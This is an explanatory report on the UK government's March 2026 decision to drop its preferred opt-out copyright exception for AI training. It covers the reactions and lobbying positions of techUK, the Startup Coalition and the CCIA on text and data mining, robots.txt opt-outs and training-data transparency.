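# The UK tech industry's response to the government's March 2026 retreat on AI and copyright

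## What did the government drop in March 2026, and what law did it leave in place?

On 18 March 2026 the UK government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option for changing copyright law to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The option it preferred in December 2024 would have let AI developers train their models on copyright works without asking, unless the owner had opted out. Most respondents to the government's consultation objected, especially musicians, writers, publishers and other copyright owners (rights holders). Many technology companies wanted either that rule or a looser one. The existing law stayed in force, and under it a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, which is permission from the rights holder, usually for payment.

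Much of the public case for a looser rule came from three industry bodies and one newspaper. techUK is the trade association for the whole UK technology sector. The Startup Coalition represents early-stage British technology companies, many of which adapt other firms' AI models for particular tasks. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an international association based in Washington whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. City AM, a London business newspaper, has published opinion pieces in favour of more permissive rules.

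### Why training a model involves copying

Text and data mining, or TDM, is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of text, images or data to find patterns. Training an AI model is one use of it. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the stages at which copies are made. Somebody first assembles a dataset, often with a web crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads their contents. The developer then downloads the dataset. Cleaning it, removing duplicates and turning the text into strings of numbers makes more copies, some of them short-lived. Training begins after that. The model predicts, for example, the next word of a sentence, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, based on how wrong the prediction was. This repeats over billions of examples, so any single work usually has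 little influence on the result.

People disagree about whether a finished model contains any protected material. A Munich court has held that a model had memorised song lyrics, because it could output them. But the earlier steps raise a copyright question either way. Under UK law, a reproduction in any form or medium counts as a copy, and the UK government considers that downloading a dataset of protected works in the UK infringes copyright unless a licence or a specific exception covers the download.

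No UK court has yet tested that view against AI training. The nearest case is the picture library Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claim shortly before closing submissions because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court decided the narrower question of whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" when Stability made it available to British users. It ruled that the model was not, because nothing showed that it contained Getty's pictures. Getty has permission to appeal.

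Copyright is territorial, so the law that applies depends on where the copying takes place. A developer who copies a novel onto a server in Virginia is subject to American law for that act. The large AI firms told the government that they train their general-purpose models outside the UK, usually in the United States. British law therefore most affects developers who can't easily train elsewhere. The UK government singled out firms that do fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Much of the AI development in Britain is of this kind.

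### What the 1988 Act allows

The main statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and its only exception written for text and data mining (TDM) is section 29A, added in 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. A researcher whose library subscribes to a journal, for example, has lawful access to it. Passing the copy to someone else without the owner's permission, or using it for anything other than the research, infringes copyright. A publisher cannot enforce a contract term that tries to remove the right to make such copies.

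The "non-commercial" condition is strict. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guidance page for its researchers, excludes any purpose that makes a profit directly or indirectly. The condition is less clear when a university trains a model for research and a company later wants to sell it. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, asked the government for guidance making it clearer that the sellers would then need licences.

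Some developers have pointed instead to section 28A, the exception for temporary copies, which is meant to let browsers cache pages and screens display them. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Its only purpose must be to send a work across a network or to enable a lawful use of it. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University, told a House of Lords inquiry that large-scale training of generative models does not meet these conditions. Her reading seems natural for a training set that a company stores, cleans and reuses, though a court might treat some fleeting copies made in the process differently.

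A London start-up that wants to fine-tune a model on legal textbooks and sell the result to solicitors cannot rely on section 29A, because its purpose is commercial, and probably cannot rely on section 28A either. It can buy licences from the publishers, or use only material that is out of copyright or under an open licence that permits the use. It can also do the copying in a country with laxer rules, if it has the money and legal advice and can get the books there. UK law does not require developers to disclose their training material, so the start-up need not tell anyone which books it used, and an author may have a good claim and never find out.

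### From the 2022 proposal to the four options

In June 2022, the last Conservative government announced a copyright exception in its press release *Artificial Intelligence and IP* that would let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose. Rights holders could still have charged for access, but they could not have charged extra for mining or, as Fintech and Digital Assets' *UK government to consult AI firms and creative sector* (2023) notes, opted out. After rights holders protested, George Freeman, the science minister, abandoned the plan on 1 February 2023. Ministers then tried to broker a voluntary code of practice between AI developers and the creative industries, but the talks failed.

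The Labour government that took office in 2024 reopened the question with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Its aims were for rights holders to control their work and be able to seek payment for it, for developers to have easy and lawful access to large volumes of online content, and for everyone to be able to see more of what goes into a model. The consultation paper offered four options, numbered 0 to 3.

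| Option | What it would do | Share of online responses | Share with emails included | Government position, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% | Continues in the absence of new legislation |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% | No narrowing of existing exceptions; no new copyright rule for models from abroad "at this time" |
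| 2 | Create a broad TDM exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very low | Not taken forward "at this time" |
| 3 | Create a TDM exception with an opt-out and transparency rules | 3% | 3% | No longer preferred |

TechnoLlama's *UK government publishes consultation on copyright and AI* pointed out that option 2 was close to a revival of the 2022 plan. Option 3, the government's favourite, resembled the EU's rule. A developer could copy any work it had lawful access to, for any purpose including AI training, unless the rights holder had expressly reserved the right. For online works, the reservation had to be machine-readable so that a crawler could detect it. According to the law firm CMS's *Copyright and AI*, the government thought at this stage that option 0 would prolong legal uncertainty and that option 1 would damage the UK's AI sector.

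The consultation drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through the government's online survey and the rest by email. The UK government's progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), first reported the lopsided online result, with the caveat that more than 3,000 responses, just under a third, followed template letters or survey answers circulated by organisations, and that the totals partly reflected the large turnout of individual creators. Most technology-sector respondents favoured option 3 or option 2.

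Template responses alone can't account for the result. Even if all of them had come in online and backed option 1, removing them would still leave option 1 with about four fifths of the online total. Self-selection is the larger problem. People whose living depends on copyright had a strong reason to reply, while a hospital or an engineering firm that might one day use a British AI product had hardly any. The figures are good evidence that creators opposed an opt-out, but not of what the public thinks or which rule would be best for the economy.

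### Parliament sets a deadline, and the Lords take a side

During the consultation, Parliament was also considering a separate bill on data. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose which copyright works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter in support, while a group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments a serious threat to Britain's chances in AI. The amendments failed, but the government made concessions to get its bill through, and these became sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development by the middle of March 2026, with a progress statement before that. This deadline determined the timing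 of the March announcement, but the Act did not require ministers to choose an option by then.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) appeared on 6 March, twelve days before the government published its report. The committee had heard from 21 witnesses over seven evidence sessions, including Antony Walker of techUK, Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition and Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA, but it came down firmly against these industry representatives. It urged the government to rule out a new commercial text and data mining (TDM) exception with an opt-out, to say publicly that developers should obtain licences, to make transparency about training data a legal duty, and to publish a final decision within 12 months.

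The committee's reasoning was partly legal. It argued that technology companies would have no need to ask for a new exception if they believed existing ones already covered commercial training. This doesn't quite follow, since a company may expect to win in court and still prefer a statute to a lawsuit. The committee was more persuasive when it described the campaign for an exception as an attempt to lower the risk of litigation by weakening copyright, and said that nobody should mistake this for a neutral tidying-up of the law.

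The other part was economic. The creative industries added £124 billion to the economy in 2023 and the AI sector £11.8 billion in 2024, and the committee thought it "a poor bet" to risk the larger sector for speculative gains in the smaller. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the sectors' sizes do not show how much either would gain or lose from an exception. The economic argument depends more on the committee's other finding, that the evidence had not convincingly shown copyright to be the main thing holding back AI investment.

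### What the government decided on 18 March

The announcement came in *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a written statement to the UK Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, along with the report and the impact assessment. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had already told a Commons committee in September 2025 that the government no longer had a preferred option, and ministers had been talking of a "reset". In March the government made that position formal and gave its reasons.

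The central reason was that nobody could predict how an opt-out would work in practice. The UK government said that if rights holders opted out in large numbers, developers would find too little material under the exception and would buy licences much as they do now. If opting out proved too difficult, especially for individuals whose work sits on many websites that they don't control, developers could use nearly everything, and option 3 would in practice become option 2. In the consultation, several developers of large models had expected the first outcome, and many creators had expected the second. The government had no evidence of which was more likely, and it also called the evidence on copyright's effect on AI development in the UK "limited and uncertain".

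The government dropped its preference for an opt-out but did not promise never to legislate for one. The Lords committee had asked for that promise, and Australia had come close to making it in October 2025, when its government ruled out a TDM exception altogether. The wording on option 2 also leaves room for later legislation. On option 1, the government declined to narrow sections 28A and 29A, which it did not regard as a serious obstacle to licensing, and it left the status of models from abroad to the courts and the Getty appeal. It proposed no intervention in the licensing market for now, and on transparency it offered work on best practice, which might inform legislation later. The only protection in the 1988 Act that it proposed to remove was the copyright in works that a computer generates without a human author, which has little to do with training.

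In March, the UK government outlined how a focused copyright exception might work for science and research, or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. Several respondents, many of them from universities and research bodies, had suggested such an exception. It would apply only to lawfully accessed material, and a company could not rely on it to train a general-purpose model or a music generator that competes with musicians. Ministers said they would gather more evidence on such alternatives and gave no date for a decision.

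The statement to the UK Parliament named four areas of work for the next phase. The government promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, meaning realistic AI imitations of a person's voice or face. It also promised a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn. It said it would review the tools that creators can use to control their works online, including best practice on disclosing training data. Finally, it promised a working group on whether the state should help independent creatives and smaller creative organisations license their work. The four areas include neither a text and data mining (TDM) exception nor a general duty to license.

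The government replied to the Lords committee in May. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), ministers repeated that they had no preferred option and did not commit to any new statutory measures on licensing. They also confirmed that current law requires licences for training. In December 2024 the same government had described the legal position as uncertain.

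## How did the tech industry react to the decision?

All three industry bodies criticised the outcome of 18 March 2026. techUK and the Startup Coalition regretted that ministers had settled nothing and made clear they still wanted a deal. The CCIA was much angrier, accusing the government of keeping the worst copyright regime for AI training of any major economy.

### techUK's "reset"

techUK's 19 March post, *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026), has a conciliatory title but begins with a complaint that the UK had once again failed to find a definitive way forward. techUK wrote that the government had "effectively parked" the discussion of text and data mining (TDM) and turned to narrower issues on which it hoped to make progress soon.

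"Parked" fairly describes what happened to the broad exceptions, because the UK government left room for "other potential policy approaches" but set no date for a decision. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright*, also described ministers as largely deferring their policy choices. "Parked" is less accurate for the focused exception for science and research, which ministers said they would keep examining.

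techUK then went through the government's four areas of work, which include transparency about training data. It called all of them important but doubted that ministers would find it any easier to get agreement on them from so many different interests. It had some grounds for doubt. Talks on a voluntary code had already collapsed under the previous government. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, had told the Lords committee in December 2025 that the two sides had spent the past year in a standoff. According to the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), he also said that transparency was probably the subject on which techUK's own members disagreed most. So at least one of the four areas divides the association itself.

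By October, the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, was still asking in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) when the summer consultation on digital replicas would begin and which minister was now in charge of the subject. This suggests slow administration more than failed negotiations.

techUK pointed out that competitor countries had either TDM exceptions or fair use, the American doctrine under which courts decide case by case whether unlicensed copying is lawful. It argued that failing to "at least match" these rules would hold back the development and adoption of AI in Britain. It hoped that all sides would "come to the table" and look at practical steps, but it did not ask ministers to legislate by a particular date or revive a particular option.

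### Walker's appeal to the Chancellor's speech

The post closed with a statement from Walker, who tied copyright to a speech that Chancellor of the Exchequer Rachel Reeves had given at Bayes Business School the day before the announcement. In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) called AI the defining technology of the era and said that Britain should achieve the fastest rate of AI adoption in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Walker argued that leading the G7 in adoption "requires a clear and enabling framework for AI innovation", and that getting copyright right was central to it. He said the UK had to resolve the issue because competitors were moving ahead.

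Reeves had not made this connection herself. Her AI strategy covered computing capacity, support for British AI companies, adoption, and workers' skills, but did not mention copyright. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, brought the two subjects together a day later in her statement to Parliament. She listed several of the Chancellor's measures, including £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit to build British AI businesses and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers. But she offered them as evidence that the government was backing the AI sector while it took its time over copyright.

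The link between AI adoption and copyright is also less direct than Walker made it sound. Adoption means companies and public bodies use AI. A hospital in Leeds can use a model that an American company trained in Virginia, and the hospital doesn't have to copy any of the training data.

Copyright can still hinder AI adoption when the user or a British supplier has to copy protected material in the UK. This can happen in fine-tuning and in retrieval-augmented generation, where an AI system searches an outside collection of documents and uses what it finds in its answer. According to the UK government's report, the usual licensing rule applies to protected works downloaded in Britain for retrieval-augmented generation. Permission is probably implied for some uses, such as when a company stores and searches emails it has received. A law firm that wants to run the same kind of system over commercial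 textbooks would probably need a licence.

Nobody knows how much this slows adoption. The government called copyright's effect on AI deployment "unclear", particularly as companies start to use AI agents that act on their own. Walker's claim that the G7 target "requires" a more enabling framework may be right, but neither he nor Reeves gave evidence for it.

### The Startup Coalition's praise for ministers

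Vinous Ali, deputy executive director of the Startup Coalition, was gentler still. City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* quoted her as disappointed that ministers had not yet found "a more concrete way forward", but she commended their "determination to get this right". She said it was critical to find a workable solution that would let British AI start-ups compete with rivals in "more enabling environments".

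Ali's praise echoed the government's report, in which ministers wrote that they must take the time needed "to get this right". Nearly everybody in the dispute can agree with that, because it leaves open what the right answer is. Ali had been more specific in December, when she told the Lords committee that Britain should pursue a fuller exception for commercial purposes "today". In the remarks City AM printed, she mentioned neither an exception nor a deadline.

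City AM's article contains some mistakes, though none casts doubt on the quotation itself. It said the government's report came out on Tuesday morning, but 18 March was a Wednesday. It said the Lords committee had issued its warning "earlier this week", but the committee published on 6 March. It also referred to Ali as "he", whereas the Lords transcript calls her "Ms Ali". The headline is easy to misunderstand too, because the "industry backlash" came from the creative industries.

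### The CCIA's attack

Matthew Sinclair, who heads the CCIA's London office, said in a statement on 18 March that the government's plans for AI in the economy would "simply not be credible" if it kept the existing copyright regime and raised the prospect of making it even worse (CCIA, 2026). Like Walker, the CCIA cited the Chancellor's speech, but it used her promise to support AI to accuse the government of inconsistency.

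Sinclair gave no ranking to support his claim of the "worst copyright regime". The UK government places Britain among the countries with greater protections for rights holders and less flexibility for AI developers, which supports a weaker version of his claim. But Australia had ruled out a text and data mining exception five months earlier, so whether Britain's regime is the worst depends partly on which countries count as major economies.

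The CCIA was also more pessimistic than techUK about the government's next steps. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew what the four areas of work would produce, but thought they suggested "an increase in the regulatory burden". Sinclair was less cautious and accused the government of "loading more and more burdens" on British researchers, scientists and start-ups. Ministers had put no new duty on developers that day, so Sinclair was describing a possible burden as though it already existed. The worry has some basis, though, because the government had said that its work on transparency would inform any future legislation.

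He ended by asking ministers to "return to a meaningful compromise" but did not say what it would contain. In December he had told the Lords committee that compromise was possible, in broad terms, around the EU's approach, in which developers respect machine-readable opt-outs. He probably had something close to option 3 in mind.

### Was delay better than a bad law?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, came closest to defending the wait. Matthew Kilcoyne, a policy analyst at its Center for Data Innovation, responded in *Lack of Copyright Reform Leaves UK Lagging in AI* (2026), also published on 18 March. He thought taking more time was better than rushing into the wrong policy, but he called the present policy "unworkable for the long term" and said the UK would never achieve its AI ambitions without copyright reform.

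These positions are consistent as long as the delay ends. The centre complained that the government had promised a clear path and then offered neither a proposal nor a timeline for reaching one. Kilcoyne did not say which law it would have been wrong to rush into. It could have been a badly designed opt-out or the stricter licensing regime that most respondents to the consultation wanted. But Kilcoyne was more specific about the remedy than any of the British trade bodies, asking for a broad text and data mining exception that covers commercial models, with copyright still enforced against infringing outputs.

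Some people on the other side of the argument disliked the delay just as much. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a prominent commentator on AI and intellectual property, who said that ministers were simply declining to decide and that every further day without a decision set the UK back. He wanted the government to commit to existing copyright law because he believed the market for licensing training data would reach its full potential only if it did.

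The complaint about uncertainty doesn't by itself favour an exception, because a firm promise never to introduce one would also end the uncertainty. techUK's case for a looser rule therefore has to rest on what the rule would do for AI companies.

### No word from the big developers or investors

No large AI developer or investment firm seems to have made a public statement on the day of the decision. City AM's article quoted neither. Computer Weekly quoted publishers, the record industry, musicians and Walker, but no AI developers or investment funds. The closest thing to a response from Google, Amazon or Meta was the statement by the CCIA, to which all three belong.

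The developers may have had little to say. They train their general-purpose models abroad, so an unchanged British law did not disrupt their plans. OpenAI and Google had also wanted something broader than the option that ministers dropped, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google Reject UK Government's AI Copyright Proposal*, so they were unlikely to regret its loss.

The investors' silence matters more for the argument about money leaving Britain. No venture capital fund said on 18 March that it had turned down a British company because of copyright. The public warnings came instead from organisations whose job is to argue for their members. Those warnings may still be true, and investors often keep their reasons to themselves, but the day's reactions contain no direct evidence that the decision changed anybody's plans.

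### Why techUK and the Startup Coalition softened their tone

Both bodies had used stronger language shortly before the decision. On 11 March, techUK (2026) called the Lords committee's recommendations a recipe for making Britain "an AI taker rather than an AI maker". Ali and Walker then wrote a joint opinion piece for City AM, *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*, for the day of the decision. Writing before they had seen the announcement, they warned that investment and innovation would go elsewhere if Britain's rules did not match those of its competitors, and that the country risked squandering its momentum. Neither repeated the warning about investment going abroad in their statements on the decision.

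Neither organisation explained the change, so any account of it is inference. One likely reason is that they already knew most of the bad news in the announcement. Computer Weekly traces the end of the government's preference to May 2025, when sources close to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made clear that the opt-out was only one of several possibilities. Lisa Nandy told MPs much the same that September. When Walker began explaining the merits of option 3 to the Lords committee in December, the chair, Baroness Keeley, stopped him, saying the government had "had a reset and moved on to a different position". Walker replied that techUK still thought the option relevant. Three months later he used the word "reset" himself, and his statement on the decision did not mention the opt-out.

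The outcome could also have been worse for the tech industry, since the Lords committee had asked ministers to rule out a new commercial exception and they had not done so. It made sense for techUK to attack the committee's recommendations while the government was still considering them. On 18 March, techUK was addressing the ministers who would write any future proposal, so it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

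techUK has a further reason for restraint in its membership. Walker told the Lords committee that many of its almost 1,200 member companies are significant rights holders themselves, in entertainment, sport and scientific publishing, for example. An all-out attack on the government for listening to rights holders would have been awkward for some of the companies that pay its subscriptions.

Advance notice can explain only part of why other industry bodies reacted more mildly than the CCIA. The CCIA's Sinclair sat beside Walker and Ali at the December hearing and heard the chair say that the government had moved on, yet he was still scathing in March. The rest of the difference probably comes down to whom each body represents and how it prefers to lobby.

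## What kind of exception did the industry want?

techUK, the Startup Coalition and the CCIA all wanted Britain to let companies mine copyright works for commercial purposes without a licence. They disagreed about whether the owner of a work should be able to refuse. techUK and the CCIA accepted an opt-out, while the Startup Coalition preferred a broad exception without one.

Antony Walker, Vinous Ali and Matthew Sinclair defended these positions on 9 December 2025, in an hour-long session before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Keeley, the chair, began by asking whether copyright holders should be paid for their work. Sinclair and Ali replied that AI training is a form of learning, which copyright does not cover, and that claims should concern what a model produces. Keeley repeatedly reminded the witnesses, who kept citing American fair use, that it isn't British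 law. Walker raised the issue again three months later, when techUK quoted him blaming the "central flaw" in the committee's report on its refusal to hear about other countries.

### techUK's market for training data

Walker defended option 3, the exception with an opt-out and transparency rules, as a "market-making mechanism". The exception would make training in Britain lawful and so attract more of it. Owners could opt out the works they wanted to sell, and developers who needed those works would have to negotiate for them. The transparency rules would show owners more of what developers had used. Walker hoped that individual creators and small publishers would sell through collective licensing bodies, which license many owners' works together.

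The exception would matter most for material that nobody sells. Walker's example, in the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, was blurry photographs, which help to train the vision systems of self-driving cars but are useless to almost anyone else. Licensing them would be very difficult.

This argument has a gap, because British copyright owners can already refuse or charge a commercial developer that copies their work in Britain. An opt-out would only restore a right that the exception had removed. Owners would gain only if the exception attracted developers who would otherwise have trained abroad without paying, and if those developers then wanted the works that owners had opted out.

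Option 3 was not techUK's first choice either. In *AI, creativity, and copyright*, Walker and Verseckaite (2025) wrote that option 2, the broad exception, would give the UK's AI sector the strongest competitive advantage. They called option 3 "a big compromise" and the very minimum Britain needed to stay competitive, and they set conditions for it: developers should be able to detect an opt-out automatically when they collect the data, the law should define what counts as a reasonable effort to find one, and industry should lead on technical standards. They also opposed applying British copyright rules to models trained abroad.

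By 11 March 2026, techUK was asking for a framework "anchored around a TDM exception" without saying whether copyright owners should be able to opt out. In its post, techUK also described option 2 as a plan to remove protection for computer-generated works, apparently confusing two parts of the consultation.

### The Startup Coalition's broad exception

The Startup Coalition told the UK government that option 2 was the only one that would bring Britain closer to its competitors. It argued that the others would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants" over start-ups.

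Its main concern was money. Ali told the peers that large publishers and large AI companies were striking deals for undisclosed sums that British start-ups could not match. She said some start-ups had approached smaller rights holders instead but got no reply, because those rights holders were holding out for deals with the makers of large language models. She gave no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

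Obeying opt-outs also costs money. According to the UK government's impact assessment, a developer under option 3 might have to recheck its datasets for new opt-outs before every training run. Multinational companies that already do similar work for the EU would pay little extra, but a small firm might have to build a checking system from scratch.

Ali did not reject opt-out tools altogether. She wanted the new standards to develop in their own time, and wanted Britain to create a commercial exception without waiting for them. Rights holders would bear the risk, since developers could copy a great deal of their work before the tools were ready.

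A broad exception might also help Ali's members less than she suggested. Many of them fine-tune existing models on specialist material, and the UK government expects an exception to have limited impact where that material is not publicly accessible. The owner of a private medical dataset could still refuse to share it or set its own price.

Some very large companies sided with the Startup Coalition. OpenAI told the government that a broad exception was the most effective way to achieve its aims. Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation* reports that OpenAI called option 3 "unworkable" because easy opt-outs could put most copyright material out of reach. Anthropic also backed option 2, while Google supported a modified option 3 alongside a separate exception for research.

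### The CCIA's opt-out by principle

Sinclair wanted an exception for works that a developer can lawfully access, with a duty to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Lawful access would cover web pages that anyone may read. Sinclair said nobody on the panel would object to excluding unlawfully obtained material. The government's options 2 and 3 had both included the lawful access limit, so it did not distinguish the CCIA's position from the government's.

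The CCIA's design differed mainly in how little it would put into law. Parliament would establish the principle that developers must respect an opt-out in line with industry standards, which would cover the technical details. Sinclair warned that more specific rules would "unravel" as the technology changed. He also thought that complicated requirements would burden small developers who were never going to provide much licensing income. In an earlier briefing, the CCIA had said that the opt-out should use a widely adopted market standard that machines could read at the source.

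A short statute would not settle which opt-out signals count. A modern language model can read "no AI training" in a publisher's terms and conditions, and some rights holders asked the government to explore whether even "all rights reserved" could be machine-readable. Under the CCIA's design, a developer might train its model before a court decided whether such wording counts. The legal definition of reasonable efforts that techUK requested would reduce this risk, but it would make the law more detailed.

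BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted a weaker opt-out. It supported letting copyright owners express a preference about AI training but did not think an opt-out should prevent all text and data mining. It thought developers should still be able to rely on any other exception that applied.

### One news site under four rules

Suppose a start-up in Manchester wants to train a commercial model on articles from a British news site and would do all the copying in the UK. The site is free to read, but its publisher uses a robots.txt file to refuse AI crawlers.

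| Rule | Can the start-up copy the articles without a licence? | Effect of the publisher's block |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | No | None on the need for a licence, which the start-up would need anyway |
| techUK's compromise (option 3) | No | It counts as an opt-out; without it, the start-up could copy |
| Startup Coalition's choice (option 2) | Probably yes | It isn't an opt-out, but may make the articles harder to obtain |
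| CCIA's design | No, if robots.txt is an accepted standard | It counts as an opt-out; without it, the start-up could copy |

For this publisher, techUK's and the CCIA's designs would give the same result as current law. The result would change for a rival publisher that has never edited its robots.txt file, perhaps because nobody there has heard of it. The start-up needs that publisher's permission today, but under either design it could treat the publisher's silence as consent. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected to this in principle, telling the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

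The answer under option 2 is only "probably yes" because it depends on what "lawful access" means. The UK government said option 2 would allow mining of works lawfully available online even where the owner had tried to reserve rights. But the publisher could use technical barriers to keep the crawler out, and a court might ask whether a company that ignored the block had obtained the articles lawfully. Ministers could define lawful access in the statute, but a strict definition would bring back something close to an opt-out.

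### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. The owner lists crawlers by name and states which parts of the site each may visit. A well-behaved crawler follows the file. The Manchester start-up's news site could, for example, allow a search engine's crawler everywhere and disallow OpenAI's entirely.

The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, told the government that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers or switch between internet addresses to avoid detection. Website owners can add stronger protection, such as a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that blocks AI crawlers at the network level before they receive the page.

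Ali called robots.txt "binary", meaning that a site owner can only allow or block crawling. This is slightly too simple, because an owner can allow one crawler and block another. But the basic file doesn't let the owner specify what a crawler's operator may do with a page afterwards. If a company uses the same crawler for search and AI training, the owner has to accept both uses or lose visitors from search. The owner also has to keep adding new crawlers to the file as they appear.

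Walker called the existing mechanisms "a blunt tool". Rights holders agree, and their representatives told a government working group that they need to control crawlers by purpose. Sinclair said that Apple and Google already offer finer controls than robots.txt alone, and that AI companies had their own reason to improve such controls, since a publisher with only a crude tool may opt out of everything.

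Several standards that give finer control are in development or already available. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for sites to allow search but refuse AI training without naming every crawler. When the UK government reported in March 2026, the group had not agreed how to treat retrieval-augmented generation. Really Simple Licensing lets owners add licensing terms to robots.txt, such as payment or acknowledgement. TDMRep can attach permissions to individual files as well as whole sites, so a publisher could allow mining of an article but not of the photograph beside it.

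Many AI firms still preferred robots.txt as the main way to opt out, arguing that the alternatives were not yet mature or widely used. Robots.txt makes sense for a developer that needs to check millions of sites automatically, but it is less helpful to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites.

### Copies on other people's websites

A robots.txt file covers only the site that hosts it. A photographer can block crawlers from her own portfolio, but the same pictures may also appear on a client's website, a social media platform and a fan's blog, where she doesn't control the robots.txt file. She could put an instruction in the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture, but platforms often remove metadata when somebody uploads a file. The Association of Photographers told the government that metadata can't be locked and that other people can edit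 it later.

The news publisher has a similar problem if another site carries its articles without blocking crawlers. BILETA, an association of academics who study law and technology, called the resulting risk "opt-out shopping". It asked who would be responsible for getting the opt-out right when the same work carried different instructions on different sites. BILETA preferred option 2, so it wasn't defending the creative industries' position.

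Rights holders wanted an opt-out to follow the work, so that once an owner had refused permission in one place, no developer could mine a copy found elsewhere. Many AI developers wanted to obey only the opt-outs present where and when they collected the data. OpenAI warned that under a wider duty, developers would need a new legal review before every training run, and would then have to remove works whose owners had since opted out and retrain.

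A central register might help. An owner would list a work once, and developers would check their datasets against the list. The European Commission has commissioned a feasibility study. But somebody would have to build and maintain the register, and developers would need to recognise cropped pictures and edited articles as copies of registered works. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, concluded that opt-outs are difficult to implement technically and will increase costs.

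Whether an opt-out covers one website or every copy of a work could determine who gains from option 3. An opt-out that covers only one website gives little protection to an owner whose work circulates widely. The British Copyright Council said that the government's proposed exception would in effect amount to free access to copyright works. If the opt-out follows every copy, developers will have to do checks that a small company may not be able to manage. techUK and the CCIA both favoured opt-outs that a developer can read at the point of collection, which would spare developers those checks but leave rights holders with little protection for copies on other websites.

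### How many owners would opt out?

The UK government's impact assessment recognised that option 3 would differ little from present law if many rights holders opted out.

Sinclair cited a Reuters Institute finding that 48% of news publishers were blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023. According to the impact assessment, an estimated 79% of top news sites now use some form of protection against AI scraping. These figures may cover different sites and measure different things, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that many news publishers would opt out. However, the government found that only a minority of sites across the whole web were fully protected.

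The result therefore seems likely to be uneven. The Manchester start-up would need licences for much of the news it wanted, while a company looking for blurry photographs or old hobby pages could probably copy most of them. This fits Walker's idea of a market in which developers pay for valuable works and use the rest freely. But protection would also depend on how easily owners could opt out. Large publishers with technical staff would find this easier than individual illustrators, so some works would be free to copy only because their owners didn't know how to object.

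### What should developers disclose?

More than 90% of respondents to the consultation's question on disclosure said AI developers should reveal the sources of their training material. Technology companies generally supported transparency, but wanted disclosure to be voluntary and only in general terms.

A summary like the one the EU requires would describe the types of data in a model's training set, the main datasets and the crawlers that collected material. Source-level transparency would require a developer to disclose individual works or web addresses. The News Media Association wanted file names, digital identifiers and the name of the publisher whose site the developer had scraped. In its March report, the Lords committee also asked for more detail than the EU's summaries provide, according to Mishcon de Reya.

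An illustrator could read in a summary that a model was trained on "publicly available images" and still not know whether hers were among them. In one survey of artists that the UK government cites, 63% were unsure whether anyone had used their work to train AI. With source-level disclosure, artists could find out, and the news publisher could see whether the Manchester start-up had respected its block.

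The industry witnesses objected to being required to disclose training data. Walker said that details of a model's training data can be trade secrets, and that if Britain forced a company to reveal them, its lawyers would tell it to train in the United States. The CCIA added that new companies often compete by choosing and weighting their data differently, and would lose that advantage if rivals could copy their list of training data.

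Sinclair also warned that detailed disclosure would provide an "instruction manual" for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants doctored material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that a future model learns to behave badly. A full list of sources could help an attacker choose which pages to alter. But altering them would not change a model that had already finished training, and attackers can guess without a list that developers will use many popular sites. The added danger would come mainly from revealing obscure sources that a developer planned to use again.

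Cost is the strongest objection for small firms. Ali pointed out that start-ups have no register of copyright works to check their data against. Even storing the records and making them searchable would be expensive, she said. Sinclair said that source-level transparency for the largest models would mean listing billions or even trillions of web addresses, and called it "the largest regulatory disclosure in history". In a CCIA survey, most respondents expected a transparency rule to delay AI launches in Britain.

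Viscount Colville, a member of the committee, challenged the claim that this was impossible. A week earlier, a witness had told the peers that developers necessarily keep detailed records of the databases they use to build their models, and that it was technically feasible to make developers keep and disclose enough information to reproduce those databases. Sinclair replied that the witness was wrong and hadn't thought through what this would mean as a regulatory requirement.

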